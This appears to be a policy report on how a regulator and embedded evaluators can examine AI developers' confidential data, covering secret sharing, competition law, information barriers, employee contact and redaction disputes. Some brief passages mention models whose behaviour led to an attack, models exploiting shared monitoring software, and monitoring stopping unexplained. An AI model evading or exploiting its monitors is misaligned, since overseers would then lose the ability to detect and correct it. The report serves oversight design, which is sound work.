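The Office could reduce the noise by weakening the guarantee, but cutting the standard deviation to 5 would require an ε of about 17, which would allow A's answer to make a result more than 20 million times as likely. It could instead count at most 20 units from any firm, which would cut the standard deviation to 28, but the total before noise would then be 45 instead of 95. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee, because four quarterly totals, each with an ε of 1, add up to an ε of 4 for the year.

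Differential privacy is much better suited to data about a developer's users. If A has 10 million users, the Office could publish how many triggered a particular safety filter, adding noise of only one or two users to the count. That would protect each user but not A, since the published count would still describe A's business.

### Calculating a total that nobody can break down

While the p% rule and added noise limit what readers can infer, secret sharing limits what the people who calculate the total can see. Each firm splits its figure into random pieces and sends each piece to a different server, so no server can learn the figure from its piece alone.

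In this example, three organisations each run a server. Firm A, whose figure is 60, picks two random numbers below 1,000, then chooses a third so that the sum of all three ends in 060. The other firms do the same with their own figures.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412 | 833 | 815 | 060 |
| B | 275 | 198 | 557 | 030 |
| C | 906 | 041 | 057 | 004 |
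| D | 350 | 720 | 931 | 001 |
| Last three digits of each server's sum | 943 | 792 | 360 | 095 |

Each server adds up its own column and reports only the last three digits of the sum. The three reported numbers add up to 2,095, and the last three digits of that give the total, 95. Even if the operators of servers 1 and 2 pooled everything they received, they couldn't tell whether A used 60 units or 600, because server 3's piece could be any number. All three operators would have to collude to learn A's figure.

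Secret sharing is one form of multi-party computation, which lets parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing that data to one another. A secure enclave could do the same calculation, but the firms would have to trust the chip.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the city and local employers, used this approach to measure the pay gap between men and women. Employers were reluctant to show anyone their payrolls, so researchers at Boston University built a web page that split each employer's figures in two in the browser. The page sent one part to the university's server and encrypted the other so that only the Council could read it. In 2017, 114 employers submitted data covering about 167,000 workers, and the Council reported that women earned 76 cents for every dollar that men earned.

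The Boston study covered 114 employers, so subtracting one payroll from the total reveals little about any of the others. With only four developers, B can subtract its own 30 from the total of 95 and learn much more about its rivals. Secret sharing protects the inputs but doesn't prevent inferences from the published total. To limit those, the servers could apply the p% rule before they release anything. They would compare the remainder with 15% of the largest figure while the figures were still split among them, and publish the total only if it passed.

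Who runs the servers matters as much as the mathematics. In 2008, Danish farmers used multi-party computation to trade contracts for growing sugar beet without revealing their bids to Danisco, the company that bought the beet. Danisco, the farmers' association and the researchers each ran one of the three servers. Danisco and the farmers had opposing interests, so they were unlikely to conspire. For the Office's total, the Office, a university and an auditor that the developers choose could each run one server.

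Like an enclave, the servers can't verify that an input is true, and nobody outside developer A will have its figure to compare with its cloud bills. The Office could check a developer's signed submission against the developer's own records during a random inspection. Secret sharing adds little for incident reports, because officials already hold them in readable form. It is most useful for voluntary surveys, which developers might otherwise not answer.

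### US competition law

Even a total that exposes no single firm can create an antitrust problem if competitors use it to avoid competing. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an exchange of information can violate that law even if the firms never agree on a price. Passing the data through a third party doesn't make the exchange lawful.

In the leading recent case, Agri Stats, an Indiana data company, collected costs, prices and output from competing meat processors' accounting systems and sent detailed comparisons back to them. The federal government sued in 2023, and six states joined. The complaint, in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), describes the reports as "loosely anonymized" and alleges that processors used them to forecast their rivals' plans. In 2009 the head of one chicken company told investors that Agri Stats's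 information showed "nobody's going to ramp up" production. A quarterly figure for AI training could similarly reassure a developer that it can safely postpone an expensive model.

Agri Stats replied that the government had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market, and that benchmarking can make an industry more efficient. The court refused to rule for Agri Stats without a trial. The two sides settled in May 2026, shortly before what would have been the first federal enforcement trial focused on information exchange in decades, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit* reports that in a related private lawsuit over turkey prices, a judge let some buyers take claims against Tyson and another company to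 trial but ruled for other defendants.

The proposed settlement contains numerical tests that a receiving body can compare with the p% rule. Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) compares these tests with an older safe harbour, a set of conditions that companies relied on until the government withdrew it in 2023.

| Test | Main conditions | Does the total of 95 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn safe harbour | At least five contributors, none above 25%; data at least three months old | No. It has four contributors, and A supplies 63% |
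| Proposed Agri Stats settlement | At least three contributors, none above 70%; data 45 days old on average, or 90 days for production decisions | Yes, once the data is old enough |
| p% rule, with p = 15 | Remainder at least 15% of the largest figure | No. The remainder is 5, not 9 |

The Office shouldn't treat the settlement's numbers as a safe harbour. They apply to one company in one industry, and B could still estimate A's figure to within 8% under them. They are also only part of the settlement, which would ban most company-level data and require Agri Stats to sell its reports to meat buyers as well as processors. A 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, requires some of landlords' private data to be at least a year old.

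The law is less predictable than it was a few years ago. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on replacing the guidelines, and the FTC's notice lists information sharing among the subjects. The Justice Department has also argued in court that even aggregated, backward-looking data can harm competition, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). MLex's *US DOJ submits competitive impact statement for Agri Stats settlement* (2026) quotes the department's concern in that case about private information on "competitor-specific or industry-wide output". Even a perfectly anonymous total could count as information on industry-wide output.

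Technical safety information carries less risk. According to the law firm Pillsbury, US agencies have suggested that well-structured sharing of cyber-threat data is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange only information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A warning about a new way to bypass safeguards can help every developer protect its users without revealing a rival's launch dates or prices.

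### EU competition law

The EU prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and its courts have long applied this prohibition to data exchanges. In Britain, tractor makers used to receive one another's sales figures, which a data company compiled from official vehicle registration forms. Four firms held nearly 80% of the market. The European Commission banned the exchange in 1992, and the Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998 without requiring proof that prices had risen. The case is a warning for regulators because the figures came from government forms.

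The Court went further in 2024, in a case about Portuguese banks that had told one another their planned lending terms. It held that such an exchange can be unlawful by its nature, without proof of its effects. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also cover exchanges through a trade association or data company. The Commission treats genuinely aggregated data as much safer, but sets no minimum number of firms and no fixed age at which data becomes harmless. When regulation requires competitors to share data, it advises them to share no more than required, and to use totals or an independent third party where they can.

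A private evaluator such as METR faces more risk under competition law than a regulator does. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings and collected sales data for makers of plastic additives, although it didn't sell the additives. EU competition rules don't normally apply to an authority using its public powers, and US law likewise largely protects state agencies that carry out a clear state policy. METR couldn't count on that protection, and neither could developers who used a regulator's meetings to exchange plans.

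### How the Office avoids becoming the channel

The Office should publish each total to everyone at the same time, with no private preview for developers. A Justice Department official called it a "significant red flag" when companies share data with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for the wider market. If the Office considers a figure too sensitive for the public, it shouldn't give it to developers either.

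Private comparisons are harder to avoid, because developers will ask for them. If B asks how its review rate for AI-written code compares with the industry's, an analyst trying to help might say that it is slightly below average. Since B knows its own rate, that answer tells it something about three competitors. The Office should instead compare B with a published standard, such as the 95% review rate below which the Office would consider imposing conditions. It should also not let developers choose what the survey covers. Agri Stats allegedly recruited processors by promising that their rivals would join, and required them to supply complete data in return for reports.

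Published totals should cover only past activity. The Office may need developers' planned training dates and expected compute to prepare its own tests, but publishing totals of those plans would show each developer whether the others intended to speed up or slow down. A developer's consent wouldn't solve this, because announcing its plans through the Office could send the kind of signal that competition law aims to prevent. Naming a firm in a safety finding serves a different purpose and needs its own procedure.

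Urgent warnings should be exempt from simultaneous publication, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. If A reports a flaw that probably affects all four models, the Office should tell the other three firms how to recognise and repair it, without revealing A's name, customers or training method. The Office should keep a written record of what it told each firm.

Before each publication, an employee who didn't prepare the figures should test what each developer could work out about the others. For example, the employee would take B's own data, every earlier report and public information about the other developers, and try to estimate A's figure, which would take less than a minute with the total of 95.

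## Working inside firms and separating staff who see rivals' secrets

Enclaves and published totals work best for questions that officials can write down in advance. When officials don't know what to ask, a receiving body has to send people into the firm. Even if these visitors copy no files, they will remember what they saw, and they may visit a competitor next.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites July's attack on Hugging Face as one reason for evaluators to work inside firms. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. The behaviour behind the attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo,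 which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, wants to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument still seems right for models like B's, which outsiders may never get to test.

### Access promised and access given

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In an essay, he compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

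Anthropic began embedding outside evaluators in October, starting with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture's work includes testing models and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

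OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Evaluator and developer | Who goes in | What they can see |
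|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data, test results and monitoring systems; approved employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their unedited reasoning; selected tests of deception and similar behaviour |
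| METR at OpenAI | METR staff, for two planned assessments | For the first, saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training |

OpenAI has given less access than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but thinks Altman has not met his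 pledge. He writes that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It could also have defended the limits on need-to-know grounds, because an evaluator studying one training run doesn't need most of the company's messages. However, engineers often mention a problem to each other before anyone logs it. OpenAI could take the messages of people who worked on that run, remove unrelated conversations, let evaluators search the rest, and tell them how many conversations it removed.

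Anthropic appears closer to keeping its promise, but it can also end the arrangement. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which makes the comparison with bank supervisors misleading, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Transluce has a little protection because its agreement with OpenAI lets it report publicly which requests for more access OpenAI refused.

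The other large developers have made a looser promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September and pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have now agreed to hire an external auditor, form internal safety teams and announce timetables for technical controls, all by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January.

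These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31 and giving it no access until spring. Hiring an auditor also doesn't mean giving it the same access as an employee, so readers will learn little about a company's openness from the Accord until the auditors describe what they were allowed to examine.

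### What an evaluator remembers

METR has agreed to work deep inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR says it has also piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Few organisations have this experience, which makes METR valuable to each developer but also a possible route for one developer's secrets to reach another.

An evaluator who has learned D's cheaper way to train models could reveal part of it to A's staff just by showing no surprise when one of A's experiments fails. A confidentiality agreement forbids deliberate disclosure, but it can't reliably prevent this kind of leak because nobody can fully control their reactions.

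METR (2026) has published parts of its confidentiality policy, which warns staff about similar slips. Even confirming that METR has no access to one model can help a listener work out by elimination which models it can access. A calendar event's name may appear on a screen outside a meeting room, and people may overhear a conversation through a thin wall. Such slips matter more because, according to a METR disclosure quoted by Gyges, METR shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff. METR also acknowledged there that some of its own staff have strong social ties to people at those companies.

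Competing companies that plan to merge need to compare prices, costs and customers to decide whether the deal makes sense, but they remain competitors until it closes and may go on competing if it fails. They often give the sensitive data to a "clean team" of outside lawyers, consultants and a few employees with no role in pricing or sales. The team works in a separate data room, and a lawyer checks its conclusions before any manager sees them. If the deal fails, employees on the team may have to stay out of competing commercial roles, often for six months to two years.

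An evaluator could copy the lawyer's check by having a reviewer who visits no developers read each team's notes before colleagues outside the team see them. But a clean team usually answers one limited question and then disbands, while an embedded evaluator may return for years and keep learning new secrets.

### Safeguards and their costs

Separate teams for each developer are the most direct safeguard. METR already lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see its answers, and keeps a separate copy of its analysis code for each evaluation. Staff refer to the model by a random animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both speakers know whose it is. Codenames protect against careless remarks, but staff who work in a developer's office will still know whose model they are evaluating.

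Complete separation also requires many specialists. At six people per developer, METR would need 12 for Anthropic and OpenAI, and 24 for four developers. If it has only one leading expert on hidden reasoning in models, three of the four teams would lack one. The Office's four teams of four would take up 16 of its 24 analysts.

The ban Reuters reported on serving two developers at once could apply to individuals or to organisations. If it applied to individuals, METR could still serve Anthropic and OpenAI with separate teams. If it applied to organisations, METR would have to give up one of them, and the developers would soon run short of qualified evaluators. An evaluator with only one developer to work for would also find it harder to criticise that developer. Applying the ban to individuals makes more sense, but it wouldn't stop someone from leaving one developer on Friday and starting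 at a rival on Monday.

A waiting period between the two assignments closes that gap. OpenAI lists "cool off periods" among its protocols for embedded assessments. The right length depends on how quickly the secrets lose value. If what an evaluator knows loses half its value every six months, a quarter of it remains after one year and a sixteenth after two. Six months would be enough for someone who saw only D's launch dates. Someone who learned a training method should probably wait two years. They could work on public research or return to D in the meantime.

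Stopping evaluators from joining a rival as employees is harder. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and METR are all based, voids most contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor. METR can choose which staff it sends to OpenAI, but it probably can't stop someone who has worked inside Anthropic from resigning and taking a job at OpenAI the next day. That person would still have to keep Anthropic's secrets, but Anthropic would have to prove any breach. Legislators would have to create an exception for a waiting period to bind private evaluators.

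The US law on bank examiners shows how to write such a rule. For one year after leaving their agency, a senior federal examiner generally may not work for a bank they recently supervised. The rule is meant to discourage examiners from doing favours for a future employer, so it does not stop them from joining that bank's competitor, which is the move AI developers fear most.

A waiting period also can't stop former colleagues from passing on information. In 2014, Goldman Sachs hired a former examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who obtained confidential supervisory documents from someone still working at the New York Fed. Goldman paid New York State's financial regulator $50 million over the leak the next year. When someone leaves, a receiving body should therefore close their accounts immediately and remind the remaining staff in writing that the person is now an outsider.

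Device rules are cheaper than waiting periods. Transluce's team will also use devices that its host supplies, so files can stay on the developer's systems. But the developer may then be able to see what an evaluator searches for and reads. The European Commission can make a developer switch off logging of this activity, but a private evaluator has to negotiate. It could ask for a log that an independent party keeps sealed and opens only if someone suspects a leak. Evaluators also need somewhere private to draft their conclusions, such as their own computer in a room where copied files are not allowed.

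Supervision by the developer's employees, the other measure that Reuters reported, has greater drawbacks. An observer learns what worries the evaluators and may discourage engineers from speaking frankly. Nobody should observe interviews, and developers should send observers only when evaluators open the most valuable files. Those observers should be security staff, not managers from the team under review.

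Limits on share ownership remove one motive to leak. Anthropic states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. To protect secrets, these rules should also cover shares in competitors, because an evaluator who owned shares in OpenAI could profit by telling it what they learned at Anthropic.

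If the developers list on the stock market, an evaluator who knows about an unannounced setback could also profit by trading on it. METR already warns its staff about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. A strict rule against holding shares could exclude some of the best-qualified evaluators, because they used to work for developers and may hold shares that they can't easily sell.

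### How to test an information barrier

An information barrier is the set of rules and technical controls that keeps two teams' secrets apart. A written policy doesn't show whether the barrier works. The easiest test is to compare the people who can open each developer's files with the people currently assigned to that developer. METR reviews access periodically, mainly to catch permissions that its normal procedures failed to remove. Checking permissions doesn't detect secrets that staff share in conversation.

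METR uses live mock questioning to train new staff for conversations. The Office could extend this by hiring someone to telephone its analysts unannounced, posing as a recruiter or a journalist. If 30 such calls produced no slips, the Office could be 95% confident, by the rule of thumb for samples, that analysts slip in fewer than 10% of similar calls. Analysts are probably more careful with a stranger on the telephone than with an old friend, so the rate in real conversations could be higher.

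The Office should also check its teams' questions for signs of leaks between them. Compliance staff at investment banks keep a confidential list of companies about which the bank has inside information, and look for suspicious trades in those companies' shares. An Office employee outside the four teams could similarly compare what A's team has learned with what B's team asks. If B's team suddenly asked about an unusual technique two weeks after A's team first recorded it, and nothing in B's files explained the question, the employee would have reason to investigate, although analysts on both teams may have read the same public paper.

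A harmless marker can provide clearer evidence of a leak. The Office could give A's training method an invented name, such as "Larkspur", and use it only in A's compartment. If an analyst on B's team used the word, at least the name must have crossed the barrier.

METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses, reviews each one, and praises staff who handle confidential information carefully. This is sensible because people won't report their own mistakes if every report leads to punishment. If the log stays empty for a year, staff have probably stopped reporting.

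### What separate teams cannot see

If the Office's four teams were completely separated, nobody there would know when all four had found similar problems. Suppose that in one quarter, each team finds a single case in which a model's monitoring stopped without explanation. If ordinary faults give each developer a 20% chance of such a case in any quarter, no team has much reason for alarm. But if those faults are independent, the chance that all four developers have a case in the same quarter is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. A shared cause would be more likely, such as a flaw in open-source monitoring software that all four developers use and that their models have learned to exploit.

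A team assigned to only one firm also cannot compare it with others. Bank supervisors avoid this problem by comparing banks as well as examining each one. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve led a test of the 19 largest US banks against the same hypothetical recession, so that supervisors could compare the banks' expected losses directly.

The evaluator METR took a similar view across AI developers in February and March 2026, when it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. By contrast, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR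 found most informative in its later study of the company's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The two studies asked different questions, but they suggest that a comparison of several firms should rely on less sensitive evidence than a close study of one.

The Office can get most of the benefit from a cross-firm group of the two analysts who may open all four compartments, one at a time. Every month, each firm's team would send them a short standard form describing any unusual events and how serious they were, but omitting training methods and launch dates. The analysts would open a compartment only if they could not answer an important question from the forms.

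When the group noticed the four monitoring failures, it would write one question for all four teams, such as whether monitoring had ever stopped without an operator's command. A lawyer outside the group would check that the question didn't hint at any developer's methods before the group sent it. Because every team would receive the same question, none could tell which developer had prompted it. If the answers pointed to the open-source software, the Office could warn all four developers without naming any of them.

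The two analysts would know more about the industry than almost anyone, so rival developers would have good reason to recruit them. They should have the longest waiting period and should never visit the firms, because a casual remark from them could give away more than one from any other staff member. The Office needs at least two analysts so that they can check each other's conclusions, but each additional one would be another person who knows all four firms' secrets.

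A private evaluator can't set up such a group on its own. If developer A's contract allows its data to be used only to assess A, comparing that data with developer B's would breach the contract. METR would need each developer's permission, preferably before it started work, because a developer that has just had a serious incident has a strong reason to refuse.

### Who may speak to evaluators

Embedded evaluators learn much of what they need from employees, and a developer can limit this by deciding who may talk to them. At OpenAI, Apollo's evaluators may speak to people on an approved list. According to NPR, if anyone else contacts them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that there is a process for getting the company's statements about what they learn informally.

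OpenAI has a fair reason for some control, since an engineer may not know which subjects the evaluators' agreement covers and could reveal a secret unrelated to safety. But an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger may stay silent if those managers will find out about any contact with the evaluators. An approved list is therefore likely to leave out some of the people evaluators most need to hear from.

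A dispute at OpenAI has made this more pressing. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

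The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they were concerned that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

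Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can have good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids. An outsider would need to see the policy and the messages to judge. Whatever the messages contained, other employees may now conclude that talking to METR could get them fired, and some will keep quiet even about subjects they are allowed to discuss.

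California's SB 53 would probably not reassure employees much, because its protection covers reports to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, and a private evaluator is neither. A developer that wants its embedded evaluators to hear bad news should promise employees in writing that they may discuss agreed safety subjects with the evaluators without asking permission. It could attach a short list of secrets that employees need approval to share, such as unreleased training methods, and allow evaluators to keep their sources' names private.

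Employees also need somewhere to take a dispute over whether they broke those rules. Transluce can raise disagreements about its access with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI could give its employees the same right, and let the committee review any proposal to dismiss an employee over contact with an evaluator before the dismissal takes effect.

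## Deciding what may be redacted and what is published

An evaluator who hears bad news from a developer's employees still has to get it into a published report. The developer can usually ask for redactions (the removal of confidential passages) before publication, and the passages it most wants to remove are often the evidence for the report's conclusion.

### When the secret is also the evidence

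A developer might argue that its new model is safe because training it took only slightly more computing power than training the previous model, which caused no serious trouble. Nobody can judge that argument without both compute figures, but a competitor could use them to predict the developer's next launch.

US trade secret law covers much more than compute figures. It can protect the knowledge that a method doesn't work, or even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability (Hattingh, 2025, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*). If the capability is dangerous, that fact may be the most important thing an evaluator finds.

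Investors can rely on an accountant's signature without seeing the evidence because accountants follow published rules. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Evaluators therefore have to invent part of their method, and readers need enough evidence to judge the method as well as the result. Cotra concludes that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement. This seems right for standards, though an urgent warning from a competent evaluator is still worth publishing without its evidence.

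### Who controls publication

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence for evaluators in September 2026 but privately sought significant control over publication. Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

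Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. It keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Some developers have apparently accepted more generous terms, since Reuters also saw a contract that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the developers' consent.

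Anthropic's description doesn't match the terms of at least one review by METR, which had already worked on several of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But even an unused veto can influence a report, because evaluators who know about it may soften a draft before the developer reads it.

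The right to approve newcomers' reports is easier to justify, because an inexperienced evaluator is more likely to reveal a secret by accident. However, it gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators who are probably least able to resist it. The right should end on a fixed date or after a fixed number of reports.

The terms that METR and Apollo Research later announced are better than a veto.

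| Work | What the developer may do | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo's two planned reports on OpenAI | Request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

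The terms for the November assessment come from an approach to risk assessment that METR published on 14 October. Its main benefit is that a developer can't remove key evidence while letting readers think the report is complete. Anthropic also can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis under the new arrangement, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

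Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, also bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI has some reason for this rule, since an engineer's passing remark may be wrong. But if an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and there is no written record, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report. Apollo should therefore use conversations mainly to find out which records to request.

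### What readers could check in METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows that readers can still learn a lot from a heavily redacted report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the work, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

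METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

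Readers can see how much this result depends on METR's choices. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Outsiders could investigate the second explanation by running new tests on released models from several developers.

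The cause of the acceleration is much harder for outsiders to check. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its accuracy. If Anthropic had redacted a simple count, they would only have to trust METR to copy it correctly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the conclusion to most of those who worked on the assessment, so METR's own staff may not have been unanimous.

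Anthropic broadly agrees with the conclusions, as White told the British parliamentary committee that asked for the full text. This agreement only modestly supports the conclusions, because a company under pressure to slow down might prefer a lower figure, while one that may soon sell shares to the public could benefit from a higher one.

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could accelerate other developers. This is partly a safety argument, because publishing a way to speed up AI progress could make things worse if progress is already dangerously fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular cut. Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that developers put competition before public safety. Someone with confidential access to the unredacted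 text could test Anthropic's argument by checking whether each redacted passage contains a usable method or only an embarrassing fact.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

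In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whoever reviews redactions should therefore read the remaining text as a whole, because the result can mislead even if every cut is justified. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from its Claude Opus 4.6 model, it read the full text and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope.

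### California's rule and its critics

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they have to publish, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the full text for five years.

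These rules cover only the developer's own documents. A large developer must summarise how involved outside evaluators were in assessing a new model, but the law doesn't specifically require it to publish the evaluators' reports. METR's right to tell readers about redactions therefore comes from its agreement with Anthropic.

Two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, Hattingh criticized rules like these in bills from California, New York, Michigan and Illinois, expecting developers to overuse them. Almost any internal information might be a trade secret, and often nobody knows for certain until a court decides. Until then, a developer that wants to hide something for another reason can claim secrecy at little risk. Unlike California's bill, the New York, Michigan and Illinois bills at least let officials request the full text.

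The signed version of SB 53 still sets out no procedure for contesting a redaction. The Attorney General could perhaps sue over an unnecessary redaction, but would first have to guess what the developer had removed.

Hattingh's larger objection is that even an honest redaction can hide what the public needs to know. The proposed exception would bar developers from redacting information as a trade secret if people need it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact it for public safety. Some existing laws make similar exceptions. California's Public Resources Code, for example, denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data.

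Legislators have a reason to add the exception soon. Courts may protect a company's reasonable expectation of secrecy, as they did for Monsanto, so a law that always exempts trade secrets from publication could strengthen developers' claims against a later law that requires more disclosure.

### How chemical companies justify secrecy claims

There is little direct evidence so far that AI developers overuse confidentiality claims, but chemical regulation has a longer record. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, companies give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about their chemicals and can claim that parts of it are confidential. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained such claims. The EPA challenged few claims because challenges took so much time, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged.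 Some companies may have done so to avoid a dispute, but the withdrawals suggest that many claims were weak.

Congress tightened the rules in 2016.

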